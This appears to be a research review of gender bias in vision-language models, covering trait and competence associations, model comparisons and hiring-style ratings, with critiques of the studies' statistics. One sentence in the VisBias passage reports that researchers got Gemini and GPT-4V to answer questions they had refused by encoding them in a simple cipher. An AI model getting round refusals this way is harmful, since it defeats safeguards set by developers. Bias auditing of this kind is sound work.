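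For the negative words, being negative mattered more than which gender the word usually describes. The positive words followed stereotypes more closely. Six of the eight that the models associated more with women are words that writers use mostly for women, and the models associated "powerful" more with men. This pattern resembles the "women are wonderful" effect in people.

A general tendency to answer "yes" about women can't explain the pattern, because it would have given women the negative traits as well.

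### A hundred traits in five wordings

In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) found the same split with a much longer list of traits. Their benchmark, GRAS, covers gender, race, age and skin tone. They took the 50 most positive and 50 most negative words from a list of trait words that people had rated from bad to good. They left out words that a photograph might support, such as "cheerful" and "angry".

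The researchers asked five fairly small models about each trait in five wordings, such as "Does the person look rude?" and "Can this person be described as rude?" With 5,010 face photographs, this came to 2.5 million questions per model. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes", as in the VL-Gender study. The table shows the percentage of words for which each gender's average probability of "yes" was above the overall average.

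| Model | Positive words: women | Positive words: men | Negative words: women | Negative words: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 68% | 16% | 0% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 54% | 26% | 6% | 62% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 44% | 34% | 0% | 98% |
| BLIP-2 2.7B | 4% | 30% | 0% | 72% |

All five models associated negative words more with men than with women. Four associated positive words more with women, but by smaller margins, and the fifth, BLIP-2, associated them more with men.

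The percentages don't fit the rule that Malik and colleagues give for calculating them. By that rule, a word counts for a gender if its average for that gender is above the overall average in at least one wording. Men and women can't both be below the average of the two groups in the same wording, so every word should count for at least one gender, and the two percentages should add up to 100 or more. The total is below 100 in nine of the ten pairs. PaliGemma's figures for positive words, for example, add up to 84.

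The numbers would make sense if a word counted only when the gap had the same direction in all five wordings of the question. The result for negative words would then be stronger than it looks, since LLaVA-1.5 would have favored "yes" for men on all 50 of them in every wording. The results for positive words would be less stable, since the direction of BLIP-2's gap would have changed with the wording for 66% of them.

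GRAS also gives each model a bias score from 0 to 100, which is the number of traits with a significant gap in at least one of five wordings, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored 98 or more, but these scores indicate little about the size of the gaps, so the directions in the table are more informative. GRAS tested gender on about 3,570 photographs with a looser threshold, p ≤ 0.05, so a gap of only 0.07 standard deviations would count as significant. Counting a trait when any of the five wordings shows a gap also makes false positives more likely. A model with no bias would score between 5 and 23, depending on how closely its answers to the five wordings agreed.

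### Smiles and good looks

Neither study controlled for facial expression, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced their results. A smile would affect the traits at the two ends of the VL-Gender results, since a smiling person looks friendly and enthusiastic and an unsmiling one can look moody or irritable. If the women in these photographs smiled more, a model that reacted only to smiles would produce much of the observed pattern. Smiles are less likely to explain the results for skills, such as planning and leading.

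Attractiveness could have a similar effect. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) showed seven open models photographs of 462 people, with and without a beauty filter. The models had to choose between two options, such as "confident" and "insecure". For 33 pairs of a good trait and a bad one, the filter significantly changed the answers in 93% of cases on average, nearly always toward the good trait. So if the women in a set of photographs are better groomed than the men, models may give them better traits for that reason.

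The same study shows that expression can't explain every gender difference. All 462 people had a neutral expression and wore identical clothing, yet models gave significantly different answers for men and women on an average of 76% of the 91 questions. That figure includes questions about jobs and living conditions, and it doesn't show which gender got the better traits. Publishing the direction of the gap for each of the 33 trait pairs would help show whether models still favor women when nobody is smiling.

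### Models that match faces to phrases

Some researchers look for the same associations in CLIP, a model from OpenAI that cannot write text. CLIP turns images and phrases into embeddings in a shared space, so researchers can measure how well a face matches a phrase. The results are relevant to models that write text because many of them, including 13 of the 22 that Girrbach and colleagues tested, use a CLIP image encoder.

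Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, took their phrases from the stereotype content model. The words for warmth included "friendly" and "sincere", and those for competence included "intelligent" and "skilled" but also "assertive" and "confident". For each word, they calculated how much better a face matched a phrase containing it than a neutral phrase:

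$$\Delta = \cos(\text{face},\ \text{“a photo of a friendly person”}) - \cos(\text{face},\ \text{“a photo of a person”})$$

Here cos is the similarity of two embeddings. The subtraction is necessary because some groups' faces match every phrase better than other groups' do. For instance, Asian women's faces were unusually similar even to the neutral phrase.

The researchers used 18,000 synthetic faces. The image generator's makers had turned each of 100 starting faces into a man and a woman of each of three races (Asian, Black and White), and then varied each person's age, smile, pose and lighting separately. The researchers could therefore compare men and women who were smiling to the same degree, which isn't possible with the VL-Gender and GRAS photographs.

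Men and women divided most clearly on two dimensions from a related theory, rather than on warmth or competence. These were positive agency, with words such as "powerful", "wealthy" and "competitive", and negative communion, with words such as "dishonest", "unfriendly" and "threatening". Asian men scored highest on both, so men must be on the higher side wherever the genders divide clearly. This fits the trait questions, where models also assigned "lead" and "arrogant" to men. A difference in smiling can't explain the result here.

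Warmth and competence depended more on the combination of gender, race and expression. Black women who smiled least had the lowest competence scores of any group, and those who smiled most had the highest. Black women could therefore score higher or lower than any other group, depending on how much the people in the pictures smiled.

Smiling changed the scores more than age did. Swapping one synthetic person for another of the same race and gender changed the scores more than changing race or gender did, so knowing someone's gender would tell you fairly little about their score. Hausladen and colleagues found that the groups were much less distinct in two collections of real photographs, perhaps because expression, pose and lighting varied freely there. They tested only one version of CLIP, which is smaller than the encoders in those 13 models.

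*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) compares 220 face photographs with 150 statements about jobs and everyday activities in four CLIP-style models. It does not test traits, so it bears only indirectly on warmth and competence. The average association with gender was 1.8 to 2 times as large as with randomly assigned gender labels, which suggests that the models link some activities to one gender.

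The more detailed results are too inconsistent to rely on. The scores associate domestic labor strongly with men and technical labor strongly with women, but the statements closest to women's faces include "caregiver" and those closest to men's include "engineer" and "mechanic". The domestic labor score is 1.18, but its confidence interval is given as 0.097 to 0.080, which excludes the score and lists the higher bound first. The score is also implausibly large for a difference between average similarities, because CLIP's similarities between faces and phrases are typically around 0.2.

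### What "unsure" shows

For every trait and skill in the VL-Gender study, "unsure" was the most accurate answer, since a photograph can't show whether someone is loyal or meets deadlines. InternVL2-26B chose it most often, at 57%, but 12 of the 22 models chose it less than 15% of the time. Girrbach and colleagues consider this readiness to judge people without evidence a bias in itself.

The models' readiness to answer "yes" or "no" may have little to do with gender. Developers train these models on large numbers of questions about pictures, most of which presumably have an answer in the picture, so the models may pick "yes" or "no" by default. MobileVLM-1.7B chose "unsure" 47% of the time, but the researchers suspect that this small model was bad at following the prompt rather than cautious.

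Choosing "unsure" also doesn't remove a measured gender gap. Suppose a model gives "unsure" a probability of 70% for men and 60% for women, and "yes" a probability of 20% for men and 30% for women. It would answer "unsure" in both cases, but the study would record a ten-point gap. Whether that counts as bias depends on the purpose of the measurement. The gap shows an association inside the model that might surface in another task, but it doesn't change the answer the user sees here.

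The newer models that Hirota and colleagues tested seldom gave a usable answer to these questions, and a model that rarely answers can appear fair. *VLBiasBench* (2024) generally found less bias in GPT-4o and Gemini than in open models, and suggests that safeguards against subjective answers may be the reason.

The associations still appear in other tasks. Hirota and colleagues tested 20 models with a face photograph attached as the supposed user's picture, and all of them wrote stories whose characters differed with the user's gender. For example, mechanics appeared more often in stories for men, and nurses in stories for women. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100, lower than nearly all the other models.

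Whether a model answers also depends on how researchers ask. In *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro the instructions from a psychology experiment and got ratings of 120 faces on 13 traits. Like people's ratings, the models' ratings varied mainly along trustworthiness and dominance, which are close to warmth and assertiveness. Half the faces were men's and half were women's, but the researchers did not compare the two groups. That comparison would show whether these models also rate women as more trustworthy and men as more dominant.

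### Forced answers and free descriptions

Gulati and colleagues did not allow neutral answers. They argue that people use general-purpose models in situations where they expect a reply, so any bias will appear whether or not developers designed the model for forced choices. This argument is good when someone asks such a question, since an employer who wants to know whether an applicant looks reliable will get the kind of answer these studies measure. It is weaker for captions, where a model can avoid the subject of reliability.

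Experiments on text-only models also suggest caution in interpreting answers to direct questions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compares three models' answers to the same questions posed as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement, and with no answer options. The format changed the measured gender bias enough to reverse the models' ranking on bias. In one example, a girl finds a math class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. When asked who is bad at math, Llama 3.1 8B chose "the girl" from a list, which is stereotyped and wrong, but answered "Neither of them" when there was no list. Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from the list but correctly named the boy when there was no list.

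A forced answer is therefore evidence of an association, but not of how often a model would express it unprompted. Negative traits are the clearest example, because they produced the most consistent gender gaps in both VL-Gender and GRAS, but a model asked for an ordinary caption would hardly ever call a stranger selfish or rude. The association might still affect captions more mildly, for example if a model called fewer men "friendly".

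To test whether a model's answers about people's traits predict its captions, researchers could ask it for both about the same pictures and check whether the people with a higher probability of "friendly" also get friendlier captions. *VisBias* (2025) comes close to this design because it uses both direct questions and description tasks. But its multiple-choice questions cover income, education, politics and religion, so they can't show whether answers about warmth or competence predict descriptions.

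## Do the patterns differ between model families and sizes?

Choi and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families and counted how many of 19 tests showed a significant difference for each model. Only one of those tests compares men with women, while fifteen compare pairs of racial groups and three compare colors. On competence, the count rose with size in the Llama and Qwen families and fell in InstructBLIP and Pixtral. They concluded that neither size nor architecture, meaning how the parts of a model fit together, has a clear effect on its own.

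This count of significant results is a poor measure of the gender gap, because the comparison of men with women adds at most one to it, however large the gap is. Llama 3.2 90B has 13 significant results on competence and Llama 3.2 11B has 12, but the gap between men and women is more than 40% smaller in the 90B model. Qwen 2.5 72B has 15 significant results on competence but one of the smallest gender gaps.

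Effect sizes are more informative. Choi and colleagues do not report any, but dividing each t-statistic by the square root of the number of pairs (9,180) gives the approximate values below. The t-statistics are in parentheses and are negative where men scored lower than women.

| Model | Women's lead on competence | Men's lead on warmth | Significant tests out of 19 (competence, warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|
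| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.38 (−35.93) | 0.30 (28.65) | 12, 10 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.21 (−20.55) | 0.25 (23.72) | 13, 16 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.37 (−35.85) | 0.28 (27.08) | 13, 15 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 0.21 (−20.43) | 0.37 (35.62) | 12, 12 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.41 (−39.33) | 0.19 (17.79) | 18, 15 |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | 0.29 (−28.01) | 0.13 (12.09) | 15, 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 (−1.18) | −0.06 (−6.05) | 7, 10 |
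| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.05 (−4.51) | 0.01 (0.71) | 15, 14 |

### Family matters more than size

The largest difference in the table is between Qwen and the other three families. If the score differences within pairs are normally distributed, Pixtral 12B gives the woman the higher competence score in about 66% of pairs, while Qwen 2.5 7B does so in just over 50%. The differences between model sizes within a family are much smaller.

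Roxo and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B rarely used gendered words. Pronouns could create part of the gap in the other families' scores, so Qwen's smaller gaps may partly reflect its word choice and don't necessarily mean that it treats men and women more evenly.

The larger model has a smaller competence gap in three of the four families and a slightly bigger one in Qwen. Four pairs are not much evidence for a general rule, because if size had no effect and each gap were equally likely to rise or fall, the gap would fall in at least three of four families about 31% of the time. The larger models may also differ from the smaller ones in training data and safeguards, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge they could not control.

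The overlap between pairs adds further uncertainty. If only the 510 scenes count as independent observations, each effect size could be off by about 0.09 in either direction. The drops of about 0.16 each in Llama and InstructBLIP would probably still be real, but the drop of 0.12 in Pixtral and all the changes in warmth might be due to chance.

The warmth figures are also more sensitive to the trade-off in the projection formulas, which is one reason the direction of the warmth gap is disputed. If the similarity between the warmth words and the competence words were 0.6, and the two scores varied by about the same amount, the raw competence gap would be smaller in the larger model of all four families, including Qwen. Under the same assumptions, men's raw lead on warmth would grow with size in Llama, although the table shows it shrinking. There is therefore some evidence that larger models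 have smaller competence gaps, but almost none about how the warmth gap changes with size.

Even for competence, a model that writes more varied descriptions gets a smaller effect size for the same average gap, because the effect size is the average gap divided by how much the gap varies from pair to pair. If larger models write more varied text, that explains part of their apparent improvement. Choi and colleagues could settle this by publishing the average scores for men and women.

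The effect sizes also weaken the paper's argument about architecture. Choi and colleagues say that Llama and InstructBLIP show opposite trends even though their language models are related, but they are comparing the number of significant tests. The gender gap on competence falls by almost the same amount in both models, from 0.38 to 0.21 in Llama and from 0.37 to 0.21 in InstructBLIP. Pixtral, whose language model comes from a different developer, shows a similar fall, which suggests that a shared ancestor isn't needed to explain it.

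The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of model. Howard and colleagues asked models to rate people's warmth and competence numerically, among other things, and in most cases found no meaningful differences between groups, apart from lower ratings for obese people. One of those models, InstructBLIP 7B, has one of the largest competence gaps in the table above.

Their toxicity scores for the images that vary by race and gender show no consistent effect of size either. They recorded the difference between the most and least toxic reply within each set of matching pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.15 for LLaVA-7b and 0.12 for LLaVA-13b when they asked for keywords about a person's characteristics, but 0.06 and 0.10 when they asked about personality.

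### Traits, skills and jobs in 22 models

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* gives the most extensive ranking of models by gender bias. For each of 22 openly available models, Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of traits, skills and occupations for which the probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women. This share covers only gender, so it is more useful here than the count out of 19, but it also doesn't reflect how large each gap is.

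The models differ little on traits. Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA had gender gaps on 95% of traits, LLaVA-RLHF-13B and Phi-3.5-Vision on 90%, and every other model on more than 60%, except MobileVLM-1.7B at about 15%. The models differ much more on skills, but not by family. LLaVA-1.5-7B had gaps on 95% of skills and LLaVA-RLHF-7B on 10%, although both use the same 7-billion-parameter language model and the researchers place them in the same family.

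The models with the fewest gender gaps may be weaker rather than fairer. MobileVLM-1.7B had the fewest gaps on traits and LLaVA-RLHF-7B had the fewest on skills, but they were also the two worst models at recognizing jobs in photographs, with 79% and 77% accuracy. Most of the others were about 95% accurate. A model that picks up less information from the picture or the question will tend to give similar answers about everyone.

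The models rank quite differently on questions about occupations, such as whether a pictured person would be better suited to being a nurse. Three of the five InternVL2 models, with 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters, had gender gaps on more than 80% of the 40 occupations. LLaVA-1.6-Hermes-34B had gaps on 80% and Bunny-8B on 78%, while most of the older LLaVA-1.5 models and the small MobileVLM models stayed below 40%. Within InternVL2 and Bunny, larger models also tended to have more gaps. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the most recent and most powerful models in their study had the strongest occupational bias, which they call surprising.

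Newer models weren't always worse. Two LLaVA-1.6 models were among the less biased, which the researchers attribute to the language model inside them. Gaps on occupations also differ from gaps on warmth or competence, because a model may have learned that most nurses are women without associating women with kindness. Better models may have learned more about who does which job, which would explain why their occupational gaps grew while their gaps on traits and skills followed no clear order.

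Counting significant results is useless for ranking models when nearly every test is significant. Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B was the least biased of their five models by the GRAS bias score, but it was also the only one that associated all 50 negative traits with men.

### More caution in larger models

Larger models seem better at avoiding a judgment. In Girrbach and colleagues' study, LLaVA-1.6-Hermes-34B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B chose "unsure" for more than 30% of the questions, and InternVL2-26B did so for more than half. The smaller models mostly answered "yes" or "no".

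*BBQ-V* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of caution in 19 models. The researchers paired real photographs of several people with short stories that omit the information needed to answer a question. In one story, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the board chair. The right response is that nobody can tell. The researchers blurred the faces, so the models had to rely on hair, clothes and surroundings. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each answer and its reasoning for stereotypes, unsupported assumptions and acknowledgment of the missing information.

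The table gives the scores on the gender questions for an earlier and a later model from each of four families. A higher score is better.

| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL | InternVL2-8B: 57.0% | InternVL3-8B: 59.5% |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 64.8% | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: 69.7% |
| Phi | Phi-3.5-Vision: 72.1% | Phi-4-multimodal: 73.5% |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 66.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 79.4% |

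The later model did better in all four families, but only Gemini improved by much. As in Choi and colleagues' results, differences between families were larger than most differences within them. Llama 3.2 11B scored lowest of all 19 models, at 43.6%, about 21 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o scored higher on the gender questions than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini (73.3% versus 61.1%). Narnaware and colleagues found that larger models generally did better in the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families too.

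The larger InternVL2 models had more gender gaps in the ranking for occupations, which seems to contradict these results, but the two studies measure different things. BBQ-V grades the answer a user would see, while VL-Gender compares the probabilities behind it, which can differ by gender even when a model answers "unsure". For example, InternVL2-26B chose "unsure" more often than any other model but had gender gaps on over 80% of occupations.

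*Bias in the Picture*, a benchmark of 1,343 questions about news photographs, found that models whose answers were more faithful to the picture were not necessarily less biased. It also found a particularly high risk of bias for gender and occupation.

### Newer open models and gendered words

Some of the most recent results for open models concern the simpler question of whether a model gets a person's perceived gender wrong more often for men or for women. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tests six models, including InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In one task, the model sees a professional with another person, such as a doctor with a patient, and must continue the phrase "The doctor and". The paper compares the probabilities the model gives to "his" and "her" to see which is higher.

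The older models differed widely. MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women than for men, which suggests that it tended to choose "his" regardless of who was in the picture. Phi-3.5-Vision's error rate was 36 points higher for men. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B had gaps of less than 4 points, in opposite directions.

When the models wrote ordinary captions, the gaps between men and women were tiny for all six. Xiang and colleagues note that the gap changed direction between two collections of photographs for three of the models. But the smaller collection has only 119 men and 119 women, and each of these three models' gaps there comes to a single picture. The researchers also counted captions without any gendered word as correct, so a model could get a perfect score by writing "person" every time. These results show that newer models seldom mistake a man for a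 woman, or the reverse, but not whether their captions make people sound capable or kind.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about ranking models, because a model's position may depend on what else is in the prompt. The researchers placed example pictures with matching text before the test picture, as users sometimes do to show a model what they want. With eight examples of women, MiniCPM-o 2.6 went from a 27.5-point gap at women's expense to a 27.2-point gap at men's expense on a similar task with one person in each picture.

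### GPT, Gemini and Claude

There is less evidence about commercial models, partly for technical reasons. Girrbach and colleagues needed the probability of each answer, which developers of commercial models generally don't provide. Asking these models for the answer itself often fails too. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Hirota and colleagues almost no usable answers to questions about people's traits. Choi and colleagues tested only open models because they wanted to know how each one was built.

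GPT-4o is the main exception, since Howard and colleagues counted competence words in its replies. Gürkan and colleagues did not compare men with women in their ratings from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared how the ratings of different traits go together in the models and in people from 11 world regions, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The models scored 0.97 or 0.98 in every region for the dimension centered on trustworthiness, but only 0.65 to 0.79 for the dimension centered on dominance. This matters for gender because people still see the clearest advantage for men in assertiveness, which is also where these models resemble people least.

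The published similarity scores differ by no more than 0.01 between the three models in any region. This is odd, because other figures in the paper show that the models relate trustworthiness to dominance in noticeably different ways. The scores are therefore not good grounds for concluding that the three families are interchangeable.

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) examines which facial features four more recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B) associate with a trustworthy face. It uses Gibbs sampling, which explores possible faces by changing one feature at a time. The models' median values for beards, a strong sign that a face is a man's, ranged from 0.48 to 0.57. The middle half of Claude's values ran from 0.16 to 0.80.

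If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as it seems to judging by the figures, a model with no preference would have a median of 0.5, with the middle half of its values between 0.25 and 0.75. The results for beards are close to that, so there is little evidence that these models rate bearded faces as more or less trustworthy. This is only indirect evidence about gender, since most men in photographs have no beard and a model could still respond to other masculine features.

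*Perception or Prejudice* (2026) had 27 models judge people's personalities from videos, then tested whether they could identify the cues that supported the judgment. Its "prejudice rate" reflects how often a model gave the right rating without getting the cues right. The rate fell across successive OpenAI models, from 69.7% for GPT-4o to 33.0% for GPT-5.4 and 15.5% for GPT-5.5. It was 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.0% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

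Smaller models also did worse than larger ones from the same developer, with prejudice rates of 55.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 55.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer and larger models therefore seem to base their impressions more on what is in the video. But a low prejudice rate doesn't rule out a gender gap, because a model could cite a woman's smile as its reason for calling her friendly and overlook the same smile on a man.

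### Which generations have results

The table sorts the models from these studies by what researchers measured. The middle column includes only comparisons of men with women.

| Family | Warmth, competence, traits or skills | Related tests of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.2 11B and 90B | |
| InstructBLIP | 7B and 13B | |
| Pixtral | 12B and Large | |
| LLaVA | 1.5 and 1.6, several sizes | |
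| Phi | 3.5-Vision, 4-multimodal | |
| InternVL | InternVL2, 1B to 26B | InternVL3 (unsupported guesses), InternVL3.5 (gendered words) |
| Qwen | Qwen-VL-Chat; Qwen 2.5 3B, 7B and 72B | Qwen3-VL 8B (unsupported guesses, gendered words), 235B (trustworthy faces, personality) |
| GPT | GPT-4o, competence words only | GPT-5.4 (trustworthy faces, personality), GPT-5.5 (personality) |
| Gemini | | 2.5 Flash-Lite (unsupported guesses), 3 Flash (trustworthy faces, personality), 3.1 Pro (personality) |
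| Claude | | Sonnet 4.6 (trustworthy faces, personality), Opus 4.6 (personality) |

Warmth and competence scores for free descriptions of men and women seem to exist only for models released by early 2025, and nearly all of the scores come from open models. Related tests suggest that newer models guess less and make fewer mistakes about gender. These tests can't show whether newer models still describe women as more competent or men as warmer, because a model can improve in both respects without changing the adjectives it uses.

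Cost doesn't explain the lack of newer results. Choi and colleagues paid about $350 to collect descriptions from six of their eight models, or roughly a third of a cent per picture. Even if a current commercial model cost many times more, a few hundred scenes in a single color would be affordable. Refusals should also be less of a problem with descriptions than with trait questions.

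## Does the difference carry over into decisions about people?

The wording of a description matters most if it changes what happens to the person described. A caption might influence its readers, or the model might choose unfairly when asked to compare job candidates. The best evidence about readers comes from letters people wrote about other people, years before vision-language models existed.

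### Letters of recommendation

Madera, Hebl and Martin, in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), analyzed 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in a psychology department at a southern U.S. university. They counted communal adjectives, such as "kind", "helpful" and "warm", and agentic ones, such as "ambitious", "confident" and "intellectual". They controlled for publications, honors, teaching and years of training to make it less likely that any gap between men's and women's letters reflected real differences in achievement.

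Letters for women contained more communal adjectives and fewer agentic ones than letters for men, with a coefficient of 0.16 for each difference. The coefficients are probably standardized, which would make each gap about a third of a standard deviation, similar to the competence gaps that Choi and colleagues found in most of the models they tested. A broader agentic measure, which counted words about thinking, acting and achieving, showed no significant difference. Madera and colleagues could not tell whether the women were actually more communal or the writers were just more comfortable mentioning a woman's kindness.

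In a second study, six psychology professors rated how hireable the applicants seemed for a tenure-track job. Each professor read 100 randomly chosen letters, plus 25 that all six read. The researchers had removed names and replaced pronouns with "he/she" and "his/her", so the professors judged the letters without knowing the applicants' gender. They gave lower ratings to applicants whose letters used more communal wording.

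This suggests that warm wording can count against someone, but the researchers compared existing letters and did not vary the wording. A writer who sees little to praise in an applicant's research may write about kindness instead, so the professors may have been marking the applicant down for the research. Madera and colleagues predicted the penalty because people associate research posts with agency, so the same words might help an applicant for a nursing job.

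It is also unclear which gender such a penalty would hurt in models' captions, since most of the models Choi and colleagues studied used the word "warm" more for women but scored men as warmer overall.

Later and earlier studies of letters agree only in part. *Differences in international medical graduates’ letters of recommendation by gender* covers applicants in pulmonary and critical care medicine. Letters typically contained about four communal words, and the averages for men and women differed by no more than 0.25. Madera and colleagues cite two earlier analyses, the first of letters for medical faculty and the second of letters for science faculty. Both found more standout adjectives, such as "superb", in men's letters, but only the first found that men's letters were longer. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* had a much larger panel of 305 professors rate letters,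 but it studied phrases that cast doubt on an applicant, so it doesn't test the penalty for communal wording.

### How people hear a flattering stereotype

A flattering generalization can also affect how the people it describes feel about the person who makes it. In *Prejudice Masquerading as Praise*, Siy and Cheryan (2016) asked 82 women on a university campus to imagine a classmate recruiting volunteers for a children's hospital. One group read a version in which the classmate said, "Women are really nurturing," and another group read the same scene without the remark. The women then rated the classmate on scales from 1 to 7.

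| What the women thought of the speaker | With the remark | Without it | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He holds negative stereotypes of me, such as "fussy" | 3.62 | 2.34 | 1.22 |
| He is sexist | 4.19 | 1.50 | 2.18 |
| He sees me only as a member of my gender | 5.51 | 3.44 | 2.17 |

These effects are very large, although the women were reacting to an imagined scene. Siy and Cheryan propose that praise for a group makes its members suspect unspoken criticism, which then makes the speaker seem prejudiced. The data from this experiment fit equally well if the speaker seems prejudiced first and the suspicion follows, so in a later experiment with Asian American participants they varied whether the speaker also rejected negative stereotypes.

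A third group of women read a personal compliment, "You are nurturing." Captions are closer to this compliment, since they call one woman warm without mentioning women in general, but the effect sizes above come from comparing the generalization with no remark. A woman who read a single caption of herself would have little reason to suspect a stereotype. The experiment is better evidence of how she might feel on learning that a model routinely praises women for their warmth. Her reaction may also depend on her culture, since *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (Siy and Cheryan, 2013) attributes such reactions to individualistic cultures, where people want others to see them as separate from their groups.

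People outside the group may be less suspicious of positive stereotypes. *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes* describes four studies of the stereotype that African Americans are superior athletes. Exposure to this stereotype aroused little skepticism, yet it produced more harmful beliefs about African Americans than negative stereotypes did. If flattering captions work in the same way, readers might absorb a stereotype that they would reject if it were stated more crudely. But these studies tested a stereotype about race, so they are weak evidence about the effects of captions describing women.

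### Models' ratings of job candidates

Models can also make judgments themselves. Howard and colleagues asked five open models to rate the people in their counterfactual images, including as job candidates. The table shows the average ratings for two of the body types.

| Model | Skinny women | Skinny men | Obese women | Obese men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 7.41 | 7.50 | 4.27 | 2.43 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.87 | 8.69 | 8.53 | 8.50 |
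| LLaVA-7b | 8.03 | 8.00 | 7.32 | 7.13 |
| LLaVA-13b | 8.00 | 7.94 | 6.78 | 6.40 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 7.47 | 7.21 | 7.13 | 7.02 |

Among skinny people, the gap between men and women is never more than about a quarter of a point. Body type makes a much larger difference than gender in BakLLaVA and the two larger LLaVA models, but a similar difference in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma.

BakLLaVA is an exception to the finding of little gender bias. In the images that vary by race and gender, it rated men above women as candidates in all six racial groups, by 0.63 points on average. The gap was widest for Middle Eastern people, with men rated 8.89 and women 7.55. But it rated men and women almost equally on job performance.

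InstructBLIP's ratings also conflict with its descriptions. In Choi and colleagues' test, the 7B version described women as more competent and men as warmer. When Howard and colleagues asked the same version for numerical ratings, it rated men as more competent (8.45 against 8.33, averaged over the six racial groups) and women as warmer (8.13 against 8.04). The direction was the same in every racial group. The model still rated women higher as job candidates (8.79 against 8.62). These gaps are tiny, and the two studies used different pictures, but the results are a reason not to predict a model's decisions from the adjectives it uses.

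Small gaps are also weak evidence of fairness when a model gives nearly everyone the same score. LLaVA-13b's candidate ratings for all 12 combinations of race and gender lie between 7.86 and 8.01, so it probably answered "8" almost every time. Such a model could still pick one gender more often when choosing between a man and a woman.

The difference is clearer in the salary figures from one model, LLaVA-7b, which gave men an average of about 67,300 and women about 64,300. Men got the higher figure in all six racial groups and all five physical categories, and the gap was largest among old people (about 73,100 for men and 64,800 for women). The same model rated women slightly higher than men on average for warmth, competence, hiring and performance. It may have learned that men tend to earn more without learning to rate women's work lower. The other models showed no consistent gap, and LLaVA-13b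 gave women slightly higher salaries on average.

*VisBias* found something similar with multiple-choice questions about 700 photographs from Google Images. LLaVA-v1.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed higher incomes for men, and Gemini and GPT-4V guessed that men had more education. These gaps were small, and differences in clothes or surroundings could explain part of them because the photographs were not matched pairs. Gemini and GPT-4V refused nearly all of the questions until the researchers encoded them in a simple cipher, which an ordinary user is unlikely to do.

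### Choosing between two people

Raj, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VIGNETTE*, built a benchmark of more than 30 million synthetic images that each show two people side by side. It uses four kinds of question:

- **Factuality:** what is each person doing?
- **Perception:** who is better at the activity, struggles with it, enjoys it or hates it?
- **Stereotyping:** which of two people in plain portraits is, for example, honest?
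- **Decision-making:** whom should I hire as a cook?

For stereotyping, the researchers used 30 pairs of opposite traits. Five pairs concern ability, such as "competent" and "incompetent", and five concern morality, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". For each pair, they calculated a polarity score:

$$\text{polarity} = S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}$$

Here *S* is the percentage of times the model picks a person for a trait when that person is one of the options. If a model picked women as "trustworthy" 60% of the time and as "untrustworthy" 35% of the time, women's polarity score would be +25. The subtraction cancels out any general tendency to pick women regardless of the question.

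The scores can be hard to interpret. People generated from the word "mafia" scored +32 on trustworthiness, and those generated from "Christian" scored −23. The answer options also name the two groups, so a model can answer partly from the words instead of the picture. When Raj and colleagues replaced the names with "the left person" and "the right person", the results barely changed for many groups but reversed for some.

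*VIGNETTE* is large but provides little evidence about gender. "Man" and "woman" are only two of its 167 identities, and just 75 images show a man and a woman doing the same activity, one for each activity. Human annotators judged the two people visually indistinguishable in 22 of those images. If a model picked the woman in half of the other 53, that rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Raj and colleagues discuss the results mostly for nationality, religion, appearance and social status, and do not give an overall result comparing men with women in either perception or decisions.

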